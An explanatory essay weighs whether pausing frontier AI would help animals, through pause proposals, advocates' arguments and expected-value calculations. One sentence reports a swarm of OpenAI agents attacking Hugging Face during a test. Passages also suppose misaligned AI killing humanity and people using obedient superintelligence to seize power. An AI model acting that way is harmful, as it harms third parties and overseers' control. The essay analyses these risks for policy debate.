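# Would pausing or slowing AI development benefit animals?

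## What a pause would be and how it could affect animals

A pause on AI development is a halt, by law, treaty or agreement, to the training of more capable frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It could last until a fixed date or until developers meet some condition. In a slowdown, companies keep training new models but deliberately take longer. Most people who call for either are worried about harm to people. They fear that AI will help someone carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, that it will disrupt the economy, or that humans will lose control of it.

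A smaller discussion, mostly among animal advocates and in forum essays, concerns how a pause would affect animals. Some advocates think that campaigning for one is among the best things they can do for animals. Others think that delay would prolong factory farming (the raising of animals indoors or in dense confinement at industrial scale), or that the same money and time would do more good elsewhere. Still others doubt that anyone can tell whether a pause would help or harm animals. Very little of this is based on measurement. The participants reason from scenarios and assign their own probabilities to them, so careful writers can start from the same facts and reach very different conclusions.

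### What each proposal would stop

The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Nobody adopted the pause, and current systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers could have learned little from them about how more dangerous models would behave.

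The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause far longer than six months. The October 2024 version of its proposal calls for a treaty signed by all UN member states and an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would have to approve large training runs and model releases (PauseAI, 2024). Nobody could train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 unless they could guarantee its safety. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres. Companies passed the GPT-4 threshold some time ago, so the proposal would now stop frontier training altogether.

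PauseAI proposes no end date for the halt and would lift it once people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. That depends on solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. PauseAI acknowledges that the problem may have no solution, and in that case it would never permit the training.

Narrow AI is exempt, and PauseAI gives the example of image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The halt would probably likewise spare software that monitors chickens through barn cameras, and specialised models that help researchers develop cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising and killing an animal. So farms could keep automating during a pause, and some of the research that might replace them could also continue. The pause would stop the general-purpose AI that might drastically speed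 up either of them.

Others would ban only superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reported over 50,000 signatories in its newsletter. Read literally, such a ban would still allow all AI below superintelligence, including models already capable enough that they could transform the economy.

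It's hard to ban superintelligence without also stopping much of the AI development that comes before it, because nobody knows exactly which training run would produce it. So *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), which draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lays out a treaty that includes a ban on large training runs, limits on AI research and an international body to monitor both. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a milder version in which developers could continue above a set level of computing power under oversight, and the overseers could order a pause if the risks became too high.

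Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold PauseAI uses. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That wording seems to let people keep using models already on the market, as long as the models aren't changed. However, the department could order dangerous systems offline, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

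The bill has not become law. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors, called for Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. In December, Sanders said he would bring the bill back when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made a more modest request in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They want the US government to support international work on methods and institutions that would let the world control how fast AI advances once AI systems do much of the research themselves. This work would not by itself stop AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination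 to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signatories leave open when the controls should be used.

Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

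At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for legislation. The Japanese news site Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) that after a large jump in capability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. Authorities could also block the training or deployment of a model that failed the safety standards for its level of capability. Blocking a model would be a kind of conditional pause, though it would apply only to that model and not to the whole industry. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei has never said whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties.

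A pause could last six months, a year or two, or forever. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that it remains unclear which conditions should decide when the limits are relaxed. This gap matters a great deal for animals. If AI would have ended some of their suffering, a six-month moratorium would prolong that suffering by six months, but nobody can say in advance how long it would continue under a halt that waits for a solution to alignment.

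### How advanced AI could reach animals

Nearly all the arguments concern transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the economy, politics and society drastically. Jamie Harris's *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025), an essay for the effective altruism community, lists possible effects on animals, both good and bad. AI could make factory farming cheaper and more widespread, or make cultivated meat cheap enough to displace farming. People might use AI to help wild animals on a large scale. They might also preserve today's ecosystems indefinitely or spread them to other planets, along with their hunger, disease and predation. All sentient life might also go extinct. Harris thinks transformative AI could arrive by about 2030 but does not claim to know which of these outcomes would follow.

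Extinction is on the list mainly because of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. An AI system that got rid of humanity might have no reason to spare other animals. But alignment alone does not guarantee that animals will be protected, because an aligned system does what its developers or users want, and most of them currently want cheap meat.

This is why people so often raise value lock-in, in which one set of values or rules becomes fixed for a very long time. AI could cause it if, for example, the first very powerful systems faithfully enforced their builders' values and kept anyone from revising them. Ordinary politics already produces weaker versions. Harris quotes Benjamin Hilton, who wrote a profile of factory farming as a problem, warning that an EU-wide ban on cultivated meat could last for decades. Under such a ban, European animals would benefit little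 even if AI solved the technical problem. A pause would delay the date at which values might lock in, which helps animals only if people's attitudes towards them have improved by then.

Digital minds are possible future computer systems that can feel or have interests. Nobody has established that any exist. Harris points out that if they come to exist, they could vastly outnumber animals, for better or worse. Harris also considers the export of animal farming to other planets a fairly small risk, because most future "people" may be digital and have no use for farms. Someone who gives digital minds the same weight as animals may reach a different conclusion about a pause from someone who considers only animals.

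### How many animals are at stake

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Official figures for fish are in tonnes, so researchers estimate the number of fish by dividing the total weight of each species by the estimated weight of one fish. Mood and colleagues estimated that people killed 78 to 171 billion farmed fish for food in 2019 (*Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually from 1990 to 2019*, 2023). Mood and Brooke estimated that people caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019 (*Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually from 2000 to 2019*, 2024). The ranges are wide mostly because fish of the same species vary so much in size. None of these figures include shrimps or other crustaceans.

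Wild animals are harder to count. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) estimates that there are roughly 50 billion wild birds, with a wide margin of error. People catch so many wild fish every year that there must be trillions of them at least. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) estimates that there are about 10¹⁹ arthropods in the soil, nearly all of them mites and springtails. That is more than a hundred million for each land animal that people slaughter in a year.

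The comparison is crude. Slaughter figures count deaths over a year, while wildlife figures count the animals alive at one moment. Chickens raised for meat live only about six weeks, so far more die in a year than are alive at any one time. Estimating suffering from a headcount also requires a judgment about how much a fish or a mite can feel, if a mite can feel anything. Still, wild animals outnumber farmed ones by orders of magnitude, so if tiny wild animals count even slightly, the argument about pausing could depend more on what AI does to nature than on what it does to farms.

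### An inequality for the disagreement

The following inequality is this text's own framework, not something the participants use. It keeps apart the things that they disagree about. Pause advocacy is the better choice for animals if

p × (G − q·C·T) > A

where the symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance that the advocacy adds of a pause lasting T years.
- G is the change that the pause makes in the long-run prospects of animals, after transformative AI arrives.
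- C is the amount of animal suffering in one year.
- q is the share of that suffering which transformative AI would be expected to remove. It is negative if AI would add to the suffering.
- A is what the same effort would achieve for animals if advocates spent it on something else.

The product q·C·T is the harm from delay, meaning the suffering that continues during a pause and that transformative AI would otherwise have ended. It is inside the brackets because this harm occurs only if the pause happens. G, C and A need a common unit, and the simplest is one year of animal suffering at its present level, which makes C equal to 1.

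Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would last five years and that transformative AI would remove 60 per cent of animal suffering. The delay would then add 0.6 × 1 × 5, or three years' worth of present suffering. Suppose also that a campaign would raise the chance of the pause by one in a thousand (p), and that the same effort put into, say, better slaughter methods for farmed shrimps would prevent a hundredth of a year's worth (A). Dividing A by p gives 10, and adding the three years from the delay gives 13. The campaign is therefore the better choice only if the pause would improve animals' long-run prospects by more than 13 years' worth of present suffering.

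If the campaign were a hundred times less effective and everything else stayed the same, A divided by p would be 1,000 and the bar would rise to 1,003. Only 3 of that would come from the harm of delay. Advocates who expect to have very little influence over a pause should therefore worry less about the years of factory farming it might add and more about what else they could be doing. The harm of delay matters most to people who think a pause is achievable. If that harm, q·C·T, is larger than G, a pause would be bad for animals, and advocates should not want one even if they could get it without giving up any other work.

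If q is negative, even a pause with no long-run effect would do animals some good. For example, if AI would make farming 20 per cent worse for animals, a five-year pause would spare them the equivalent of one year of suffering at present levels.

Most of the disputes concern one of these variables. G depends on whether a future that goes well for people also goes well for animals, and on whether anyone would use the extra time to improve the values and methods that shape AI. The dispute over whether transformative AI would end animal farming is about q, and the dispute over whether advocates could bring about a pause at all is about p.

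The inequality simplifies a good deal. C changes from year to year with the number of farmed animals. A pause of T years may delay transformative AI by less than T if developers catch up quickly afterwards, and under a conditional halt nobody knows T in advance. T and G are also connected, because a longer pause increases both the harm from delay and the time available to improve things. The inequality omits benefits and harms to people, so someone could reject pause advocacy on these terms and still favour a pause for human reasons. G is probably the weakest point, because it lies furthest in the future and might be negative. People who can't say whether G is positive or negative will get no answer from the inequality, however well they know the other terms.

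## The case that a pause would help animals

In March 2026 Michael Dickens, who writes for the effective altruism community about where money and effort do the most good, ranked eleven ways to help animals in a world with transformative AI. He put campaigning for a pause first, followed by research into better plans, research on how to make a superintelligent AI care about animals, and efforts to get AI companies to train animal-friendly models. Conventional animal advocacy, such as campaigns for cage-free eggs, came ninth. Dickens says he holds the ranking weakly, and he gives only a few brief points for and against each idea.

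He expects transformative AI to end factory farming, either by wiping out humanity or by working out how to produce meat without animals, so he ranks using AI to improve conditions on farms second from the bottom. He cares mostly about how each idea would affect animals over the very long run, so his case for a pause depends almost entirely on G, the change a pause makes to animals' long-run prospects.

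### Dickens's reasons

Dickens would want a pause even if he didn't care about animals, because he thinks misaligned AI could well kill everyone and a pause would give researchers more time to prevent that. If they fail, nobody will be left to help animals, and the rest of his list will have been for nothing.

But preventing extinction benefits animals only if the future is worth having for them. Dickens thinks it probably is. In *Which is better for sentient beings*, he puts the chance that an aligned superintelligence would be good for sentient beings above 75 per cent if it acts on "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder), and above 60 per cent if it does what its controllers want and lets them correct it. If developers lock in today's values, he expects a future that is probably not terrible but falls far short of what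 was possible. These are personal estimates that depend heavily on his belief that people who think harder about ethics come to care more about animals.

He is less confident in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He gives a 40 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, and 15 per cent to each of four other possibilities: alignment turns out to be easy, superintelligence takes a long time to arrive, humanity decides not to build it, or nothing much happens. If humanity pauses or superintelligence is slow to arrive, he thinks researchers could solve alignment "the hard way". He gives such a deep solution an 80 per cent chance of being good for animals, compared with 50 per cent for today's popular techniques.

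Those figures allow a rough calculation of a pause's effect, though Dickens doesn't make it himself. It covers only the worlds where superintelligence arrives soon, which are the 40 per cent with misaligned AI and the 15 per cent where alignment is easy. Without a pause, about 73 per cent of these worlds end in extinction, about 14 per cent go well for animals and about 14 per cent go badly, if every surviving future that isn't good counts as bad. If a pause led to a deep solution in all these worlds, the chance of a good future would rise by 66 percentage points to 80 per cent. The chance of a bad future would also rise, by about 6 points to 20 per cent, because more worlds would survive.

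About 58 of those 66 points come from worlds where AI would otherwise have killed everyone, and only 8 come from replacing today's alignment methods with better ones. So Dickens's case depends mainly on the premise that a surviving world is better for animals, on average, than an empty one. If a bad future would be more than ten times as bad as a good future would be good, then by the same numbers the pause does harm. The calculation also favors the pause by assuming that researchers always find a solution eventually.

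Dickens also wants time to work out what would help animals. Few advocates work on what happens to animals after transformative AI, and he doubts they will find good answers before it arrives. His other ideas include recruiting people to the field and researching how to align superintelligence with animals' interests, but he worries that recruiting may take too long and that the research won't get far in the time available. A pause would make all of this work more valuable.

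That argument assumes advocates would use the time well. Dickens himself expects research into new plans to reach diminishing returns fairly quickly. If he's right, the first year of a pause would help planners much more than the tenth. Slower work, such as changing public attitudes, could still benefit from the later years.

His remaining reason is that he suspects the alignment methods that take longest to develop would also be best for animals. Companies now train their models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and most people don't give animals much weight. In *Which types of AI alignment research*, he adds that tools for looking inside a model might let developers find concern for animals and remove it. But as far as he knows, nobody has seriously studied which methods favour animals. He also expects developers to use whatever works, so a pause would help in this way only if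 it changed what works or gave developers a reason to choose differently.

### What he concedes

Dickens admits that a pause is harder to achieve than some of the other ideas on his list. He guesses that a superintelligence developed later would be more likely to take animals into account, but he calls this highly uncertain.

The uncertainty about later AI doesn't weaken Dickens's case much because, on his figures, most of the benefit comes from avoiding extinction, which doesn't require anyone to become kinder to animals in the meantime. The difficulty of getting a pause weakens it more, because it makes p in the inequality small. Dickens accepts that showing that extra time helps animals doesn't show that pause advocacy is a good use of money. However, his own rough cost model, which has very uncertain inputs, indirectly favours pause advocacy over work on making AI care about animals.

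He doesn't mention delay as a drawback. But he expects transformative AI to end factory farming whether or not humanity survives, and if he is right, a pause would keep the farms running for longer. He may consider those extra years insignificant next to the very long run, which would fit with the rest of the list. An advocate who gives more weight to animals alive today would have to count those extra years against a pause.

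### When a pause is the right thing to work on

In *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (May 2026), Dickens argues that the right work depends on how soon superintelligence arrives and whether researchers are on track to align it. The table shows what he recommends in each case. He uses "moral circle" to mean the set of beings whose interests people take into account.

| If superintelligence is... | ...advocates should work on |
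| --- | --- |
| far off | moral philosophy, decision theory, new approaches to alignment, widening the moral circle, traditional animal advocacy |
| near, with alignment on track | aligning superintelligence with the welfare of all sentient beings, making current models friendlier to animals, advocacy aimed at AI developers |
| near, with alignment off track | campaigning for a pause, safety regulation, alignment research |

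If superintelligence is near and nobody knows how to align it, persuading every AI company to train its models to care about chickens would make no difference, because the superintelligence would not keep the values its developers tried to give it. Dickens thinks the only useful ways to help animals in that situation are to stop superintelligence from being built or to help solve alignment first.

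The case for pause advocacy therefore depends on how likely that situation is. In Dickens's estimates above, misaligned worlds outnumber easily aligned ones by 40 to 15. Someone who reversed those odds could accept his framework and still work on the values of AI models instead of on a pause. Dickens thinks individuals should often specialise, because they get better at their work over time, but that the community should prepare for more than one future.

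A long enough pause would also put superintelligence far off again, giving moral philosophy and traditional animal advocacy time to produce results. This makes pause advocacy and slow work on public attitudes more compatible than they first appear, at least for a community large enough to do both.

Some commenters thought the categories were too rigid. One pointed out that automated AI researchers could do a huge amount of work quickly, so foundational research might be possible even if superintelligence is only a few years away. That would weaken the case for pausing to gain time, provided the automated researchers were trustworthy and somebody asked them to work on animals. Another thought that decision theory could help people influence even an unaligned superintelligence to treat sentient beings better. If so, Dickens overstates his case in saying that no other work would help in the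 off-track case.

Commenters also pointed out that solving alignment doesn't settle who controls the AI. Someone could use an obedient superintelligence to seize power, and that person might not care about animals. Dickens had considered this danger in March but put work on preventing it last on his list, because he thought it less important and less tractable than misalignment. An advocate who worries more about a takeover by people may want something other than a pause, such as rules that stop any one company or government from controlling the technology. A pause might give lawmakers time to write those rules, but it wouldn't ensure that they did.

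### If no future with transformative AI is good enough

Dickens wants a pause so that a better superintelligence can follow it. The forum writer Jo_ describes a different argument for a pause in a survey of projects that two people could attempt with a year's funding. If every outcome with transformative AI except extinction involves the worst harms to animals, it would be logical to focus on stopping transformative AI, for example by pausing development, banning superintelligence or setting strict red lines.

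Jo_ presents this as a possibility without endorsing it, and found nothing in the survey strongly compelling. Joining in would be easy enough, since groups like PauseAI are looking for volunteers. Jo_ treats whether these groups can restrain AI as a separate question, and suggests that people may be neglecting the track record of public-facing advocacy.

This argument depends on its premise, which Matrice Jacobine came close to stating in a March 2026 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Toby Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026) opened the debate on whether AGI, or AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. Jacobine thought it plausible that people's behaviour shows they want animals to suffer for its own sake. If so, better alternatives to meat wouldn't help, and humanity would be on course for astronomical suffering unless it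 went extinct.

That seems too strong. People who buy chicken show that they're willing to tolerate the chicken's suffering, but they could be buying it for taste, price or habit. If they wanted the suffering itself, they would be disappointed to learn that their chicken had lived well, and few people would be. OscarD, another participant in Tremlett's thread, predicted the opposite. He expects that once AI makes most things cheap, people's ultimate values will matter more, and that more people value animals' welfare than value animals' suffering.

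A weaker version of Jo_'s premise is easier to defend. Another participant in the debate thought that AGI would be good for animals in most scenarios but bad for them on average, under assumptions common among animal advocates in effective altruism. The average is bad because there is a small chance that AGI spreads wild animals to other planets, where many might live bad lives. This participant put the chance at 0.1 per cent or less for an AI outside human control, and at least ten times higher for an AI friendly to humans.

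A probability ten times higher would be about 1 per cent. At those odds, the average outcome is negative if the bad outcome is more than 99 times as bad as the usual outcome is good. That's possible, since other planets could hold far more animals than Earth does. But changing the probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand can completely change an estimate like this, and nobody has evidence to rule out either figure. The participant held the view tentatively and refused to base decisions on it.

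Anyone who accepted Jo_'s premise would need a much stricter policy than most pause campaigners propose. PauseAI would lift its halt if its conditions were met, which Dickens would see as a success. But if every future in which humanity develops transformative AI and survives is terrible for animals, the halt would have to be permanent, because lifting it would bring on the disaster it was meant to prevent. Work on alignment would look bad too, because it makes those futures more likely.

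A permanent ban on transformative AI would help animals only if futures with the technology would be worse for them than a world without it. In that world, factory farms would keep operating until people closed them by ordinary means, and wild animals would go on dying of hunger and disease. OscarD thinks superintelligence is close to the only hope for wild animals. If he's right, a permanent ban would give up the best chance most animals have.

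### Refusing the gamble

Tristan Katz, another participant in the debate, had a more moderate objection. He gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of being good for animals, but said he would not risk losing everything for a 20 per cent chance of winning everything. He called it "a terrible gamble" and said that "we shouldn't do it". He didn't mention a pause, but declining the bet seems to require stopping or delaying AGI.

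With a 20 per cent chance of a gain and an 80 per cent chance of an equally large loss, the expected result is 0.2 − 0.8, a loss of 0.6 times the stake, so even someone who isn't cautious would refuse the bet. The gain would have to be more than four times the loss for the bet to be worth taking. At those odds, the argument is an ordinary appeal to expected value, and it persuades only people who share Katz's pessimism.

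It's unclear how he arrived at 20 per cent. In one of his scenarios, AGI helps people make better decisions, which he thinks would be great for wild animals. In the other, which he considers more likely, AGI makes the decisions itself. It might then start from human values and reason its way to caring more about animals, or it might lock in people's current values. He considers these two outcomes about equally likely and thinks only the lock-in would be bad. By that reasoning, good outcomes should get at least half of the probability.

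With better odds, a person's attitude to risk starts to matter. Dickens told the same forum that he had estimated a 70 per cent chance that AGI would go well for animals. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the expected gain is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 times the stake, so someone who cares only about the average should take the bet. But someone who counts a loss as three times as important as an equal gain would get 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, and refuse it. Two advocates could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause. Refusing is most reasonable when no later generation could correct the mistake, as would be the case under value lock-in.

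Whether refusing the bet makes sense also depends on how animals would fare without AGI. Katz expects that people would gradually care more about animals, and that concern for wild animals could at least become normal. That prospect is a good reason to refuse. But Katz admits that if the movement for wild animals fails, even locking in today's values "doesn't look that bad". A hen in a battery cage has very little to lose from the bet, so an advocate who focuses mainly on farmed animals and doubts that things will improve for them has less reason to refuse.

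A temporary pause also has to improve the odds. If AGI is a 20 per cent bet today and still is when the pause ends, the pause has only delayed the gamble. Katz's argument therefore works only if the halt is permanent or if the extra time would help for one of the reasons Dickens gives.

### From wild animals to PauseAI US

Holly Elmore is the clearest example of someone who moved from animal work to pause campaigning. She has a PhD in evolutionary biology from Harvard and spent three years researching wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She had known about AI safety for about a decade through effective altruism but only started working on it in April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, as she explains in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She later founded PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, according to Fortune's *Pause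 AI and Stop AI* (2026).

Elmore states the link to animals most directly on the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page: "Existential safety is every person and every animal's safety." She says she founded the group because she felt a duty to protect sentient creatures. Her argument is close to Dickens's point about misaligned AI and has the same weakness. It shows that animals share the danger of extinction with people, but it barely addresses what happens to them if everyone survives.

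Holly Elmore, like Katz, objects to the gamble. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she says that the heads of AI companies are more willing to take risks than most people, who would reject the danger if they understood it. She would like humanity to try every way of making AI safe first, even if that took a century. She would feel much better about going ahead if people then voted for it in a truly representative worldwide discussion. Animals would have no vote, so people could decide fairly among themselves and still be gambling with animals' lives without the animals' consent.

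Elmore's most detailed argument from her animal research concerns digital minds. In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, she explains that researchers can make reasonable guesses about what other animals feel, based on behaviour that goes with pain or pleasure, because animal and human brains share an evolutionary origin. Language models don't share that origin. Elmore doesn't claim that they're sentient, but she says that if they are, giving the right answer might feel good to them, or they might be answering under threat of terrible pain, and people might not be able to tell which from what the models say. Since developers could be creating minds that suffer, she thinks they should stop until someone understands more.

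One commenter replied that a pause on more advanced AI wouldn't stop people from running the models they already have. People might use many more copies of weaker models to do the work of one larger model, which would increase total suffering if the weaker models can suffer. The commenter compared this to the "small animal replacement problem", in which people who switch from beef to chicken cause more animals to suffer because it takes many chickens to replace one cow. Elmore accepted that this could happen in principle, but still thought it mattered more to have more time and to create fewer kinds of possibly sentient model in the meantime.

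Her answer also drew on her experience with animal advocacy. People understand why someone would be a vegetarian, she said, but they don't understand why someone would eat certain wild-caught fish and refuse chicken, even if that diet causes less suffering. She thinks a simple demand to stop is better at persuading people and changing norms. In another forum discussion, a campaigner for a ban on fur farming said that "Pause AI", like a ban, is a simple request that's hard to misinterpret.

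Another commenter objected that a long moratorium could leave society too cautious to create new kinds of happy beings, which would be a huge loss if the caution lasted. Elmore replied that she considers suffering more likely in a newly created mind than the commenter does, and that she believes creating a life of suffering is wrong while failing to create a happy life is not. Her conclusion depends heavily on these two beliefs. Someone who shared them might also want to keep people from taking farmed or wild animals to other planets, because that would prevent suffering without, on this view, harming the animals that never exist.

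Elmore doesn't claim that a pause would make life better for the animals now on farms. She also says she rarely discusses digital sentience in her work for PauseAI US, because the group is trying to teach the public about the dangers advanced AI poses to people.

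## The case that delay would prolong animal suffering

If transformative AI would end factory farming, each year of a pause would mean another year of factory farming. People slaughter roughly 220 million land animals a day for food, so even a short delay would affect a huge number. A pause would also prolong hunger and disease among wild animals if AI would have helped people relieve them. Anyone who expects AI to do these things has a reason to oppose a pause, or at least to want a short one.

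Few people have made this argument for animals at any length. The most detailed versions are about people who will die of diseases that AI might have cured. But some animal advocates share the premise that AI could bring progress sooner. The forum essay *Strategic considerations from AI and alternative proteins* suggests that self-improving AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, though it advises taking this with "a huge grain of salt". That would be great news for anyone who expected factory farming to end within a century.

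Taken literally, those figures give a rough idea of how long a pause would delay the end of factory farming. Suppose that ending it takes a hundred years of ordinary progress, and that AI makes progress ten times faster. Without a pause, factory farming ends in ten years. With a five-year pause, people do the first five years' worth of work at the ordinary speed, and AI then does the other 95 years' worth in nine and a half. Factory farming then ends after fourteen and a half years, a delay of four and a half. A permanent ban on such AI would delay the end by ninety years.

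### Counting the animals

In the inequality from the first section, the harm from delay is q·C·T, where q is the share of suffering that AI would remove, C is a year of suffering, and T is the length of the pause in years. The table shows this harm in numbers of animals for a five-year pause, assuming that slaughter stays constant at the figures given earlier, 80 billion land animals and 78 to 171 billion farmed fish a year.

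| Share of suffering AI would remove (q) | Extra land animals slaughtered | Extra farmed fish killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 360 billion | 351–770 billion |
| 0.5 | 200 billion | 195–428 billion |
| 0.1 | 40 billion | 39–86 billion |
| −0.2 | 80 billion fewer | 78–171 billion fewer |

The table treats q as the share of animals that farms would stop raising. AI could also halve suffering by giving the same number of animals better lives, which wouldn't change the slaughter figures. The table also leaves out shrimps and insects. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking thinks people farm more invertebrates than vertebrates, hundreds of billions a year if not trillions.

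Fishing is harder to include. If AI replaced half of the wild catch, a five-year delay would mean people caught another 2.8 to 5.5 trillion fish. But fish that aren't caught die in other ways, and starving or being eaten alive may be no better than being caught.

For wild animals in general, the harm from delay could be far larger than any in the table. About 10¹⁹ arthropods live in the soil. If AI gave just one in a million of them a better life, that would be ten trillion animals, dozens of times the number of land animals and fish that farms kill in a year. But it's hard to say what would make a mite's life better. And if AI helped people spread ecosystems to other planets, q for wild animals would be negative and a delay would be good for them.

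People also disagree a lot about q for farmed animals. In Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?*, Lewis Bollard, who works on farmed animal welfare, points out that the world already has enough wealth to end factory farming many times over, but people choose not to. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* predicts that cautious regulators will sharply curtail AI. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* notes that people also farm animals for fur, research and pet food, so cheap cultivated meat wouldn't close every farm.

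q should include only the relief that a pause would delay. If specialised software can make cultivated meat cheap, and a pause exempts that software, animals don't have to wait for that relief until the pause ends.

### The break-even point

Suppose that things can go badly for animals after transformative AI arrives, and that in the bad future their suffering continues at today's level for N years after the pause would have ended. Suppose also that a pause raises the chance of avoiding that future by D. On average, the pause then prevents D·N·C of suffering, and it adds q·C·T through the delay. It helps animals if

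D·N·C > q·C·T

C appears on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves

D > q·T/N

This means that the number of animals doesn't affect the answer. Hundreds of billions of extra deaths sound like a decisive objection to a pause, but a bad future contains the same billions every year. (The number still matters when advocates compare a pause with other work they could do.)

With a five-year pause and q = 0.5, the delay adds two and a half years' worth of suffering. To outweigh this, the pause has to raise the chance of avoiding the bad future by more than 0.25 percentage points if that future would last 1,000 years, or by more than 5 points if it would last 50. The table gives the break-even value of D for other cases with a five-year pause.

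| | N = 50 years | N = 1,000 years | N = 1 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| q = 0.5 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.00025% |
| q = 0.9 | 9% | 0.45% | 0.00045% |

The bar varies by a factor of nine across plausible values of q and by a factor of thousands across plausible values of N, so it depends much more on the length of the future at stake than on how good AI would be for farmed animals.

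One way to estimate N is by how easily people could correct a bad outcome. If they had a 2 per cent chance of ending it each year, it would last 50 years on average, while a 0.1 per cent chance would mean 1,000 years. Someone who expects values to be locked in after transformative AI should therefore use a larger N than someone who thinks societies will still be able to change their minds. N can also account for the number of animals suffering. On this measure, a century with ten times as many suffering animals as today is as bad as a thousand years at the present level.

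People who are optimistic about AI have another reason to doubt that a pause would help. In the simplest case, AI either ends animal suffering or leaves it as it is, and q is the chance that it ends it. If q is 0.9, the chance that suffering continues is only 10 per cent, so a pause can reduce it by at most 10 percentage points. If N is 50, a five-year pause would have to cut that chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent to break even.

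The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the bad future would end on the same date with or without a pause. If AI locked in bad values for 1,000 years from whenever it arrived, a pause would delay those 1,000 years without shortening them. All the farming during the pause would then be extra, and the bar would be T/N, or 0.5 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent.

D could also be negative. In *A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions*, Jo_ says it is unclear whether humans settling space would be better than misaligned AI doing it. If human settlement would be worse for animals, a pause that keeps humans in charge makes the worse future more likely, and animals lose both from the delay and from what follows it. But if q is negative, a pause can help even when D is slightly below zero.

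### Barnett on the standard case for delay

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks effective altruists dismiss the downsides of delay too easily. They usually argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while a delay would only postpone that value by a few years. On this view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long wait, and a pause could reduce that risk by giving researchers time to make AI safer.

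Barnett accepts this kind of reasoning for an asteroid that would permanently wipe out civilisation. But AI that killed or displaced humanity might build its own civilisation, possibly with sentient members. A utilitarian who wants to maximise wellbeing, no matter whose, needs some reason to think that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Barnett thinks that advocates of delay rarely give such a reason, so he concludes that they are really relying on an attachment to the human species. He grants that a utilitarian could still argue for delay, for example by showing that the AIs wouldn't be conscious or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering.

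One commenter thought he was shifting the burden of proof, since he gave no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. Another argued that people share far more of their values with the next generation of humans than they would with AI systems.

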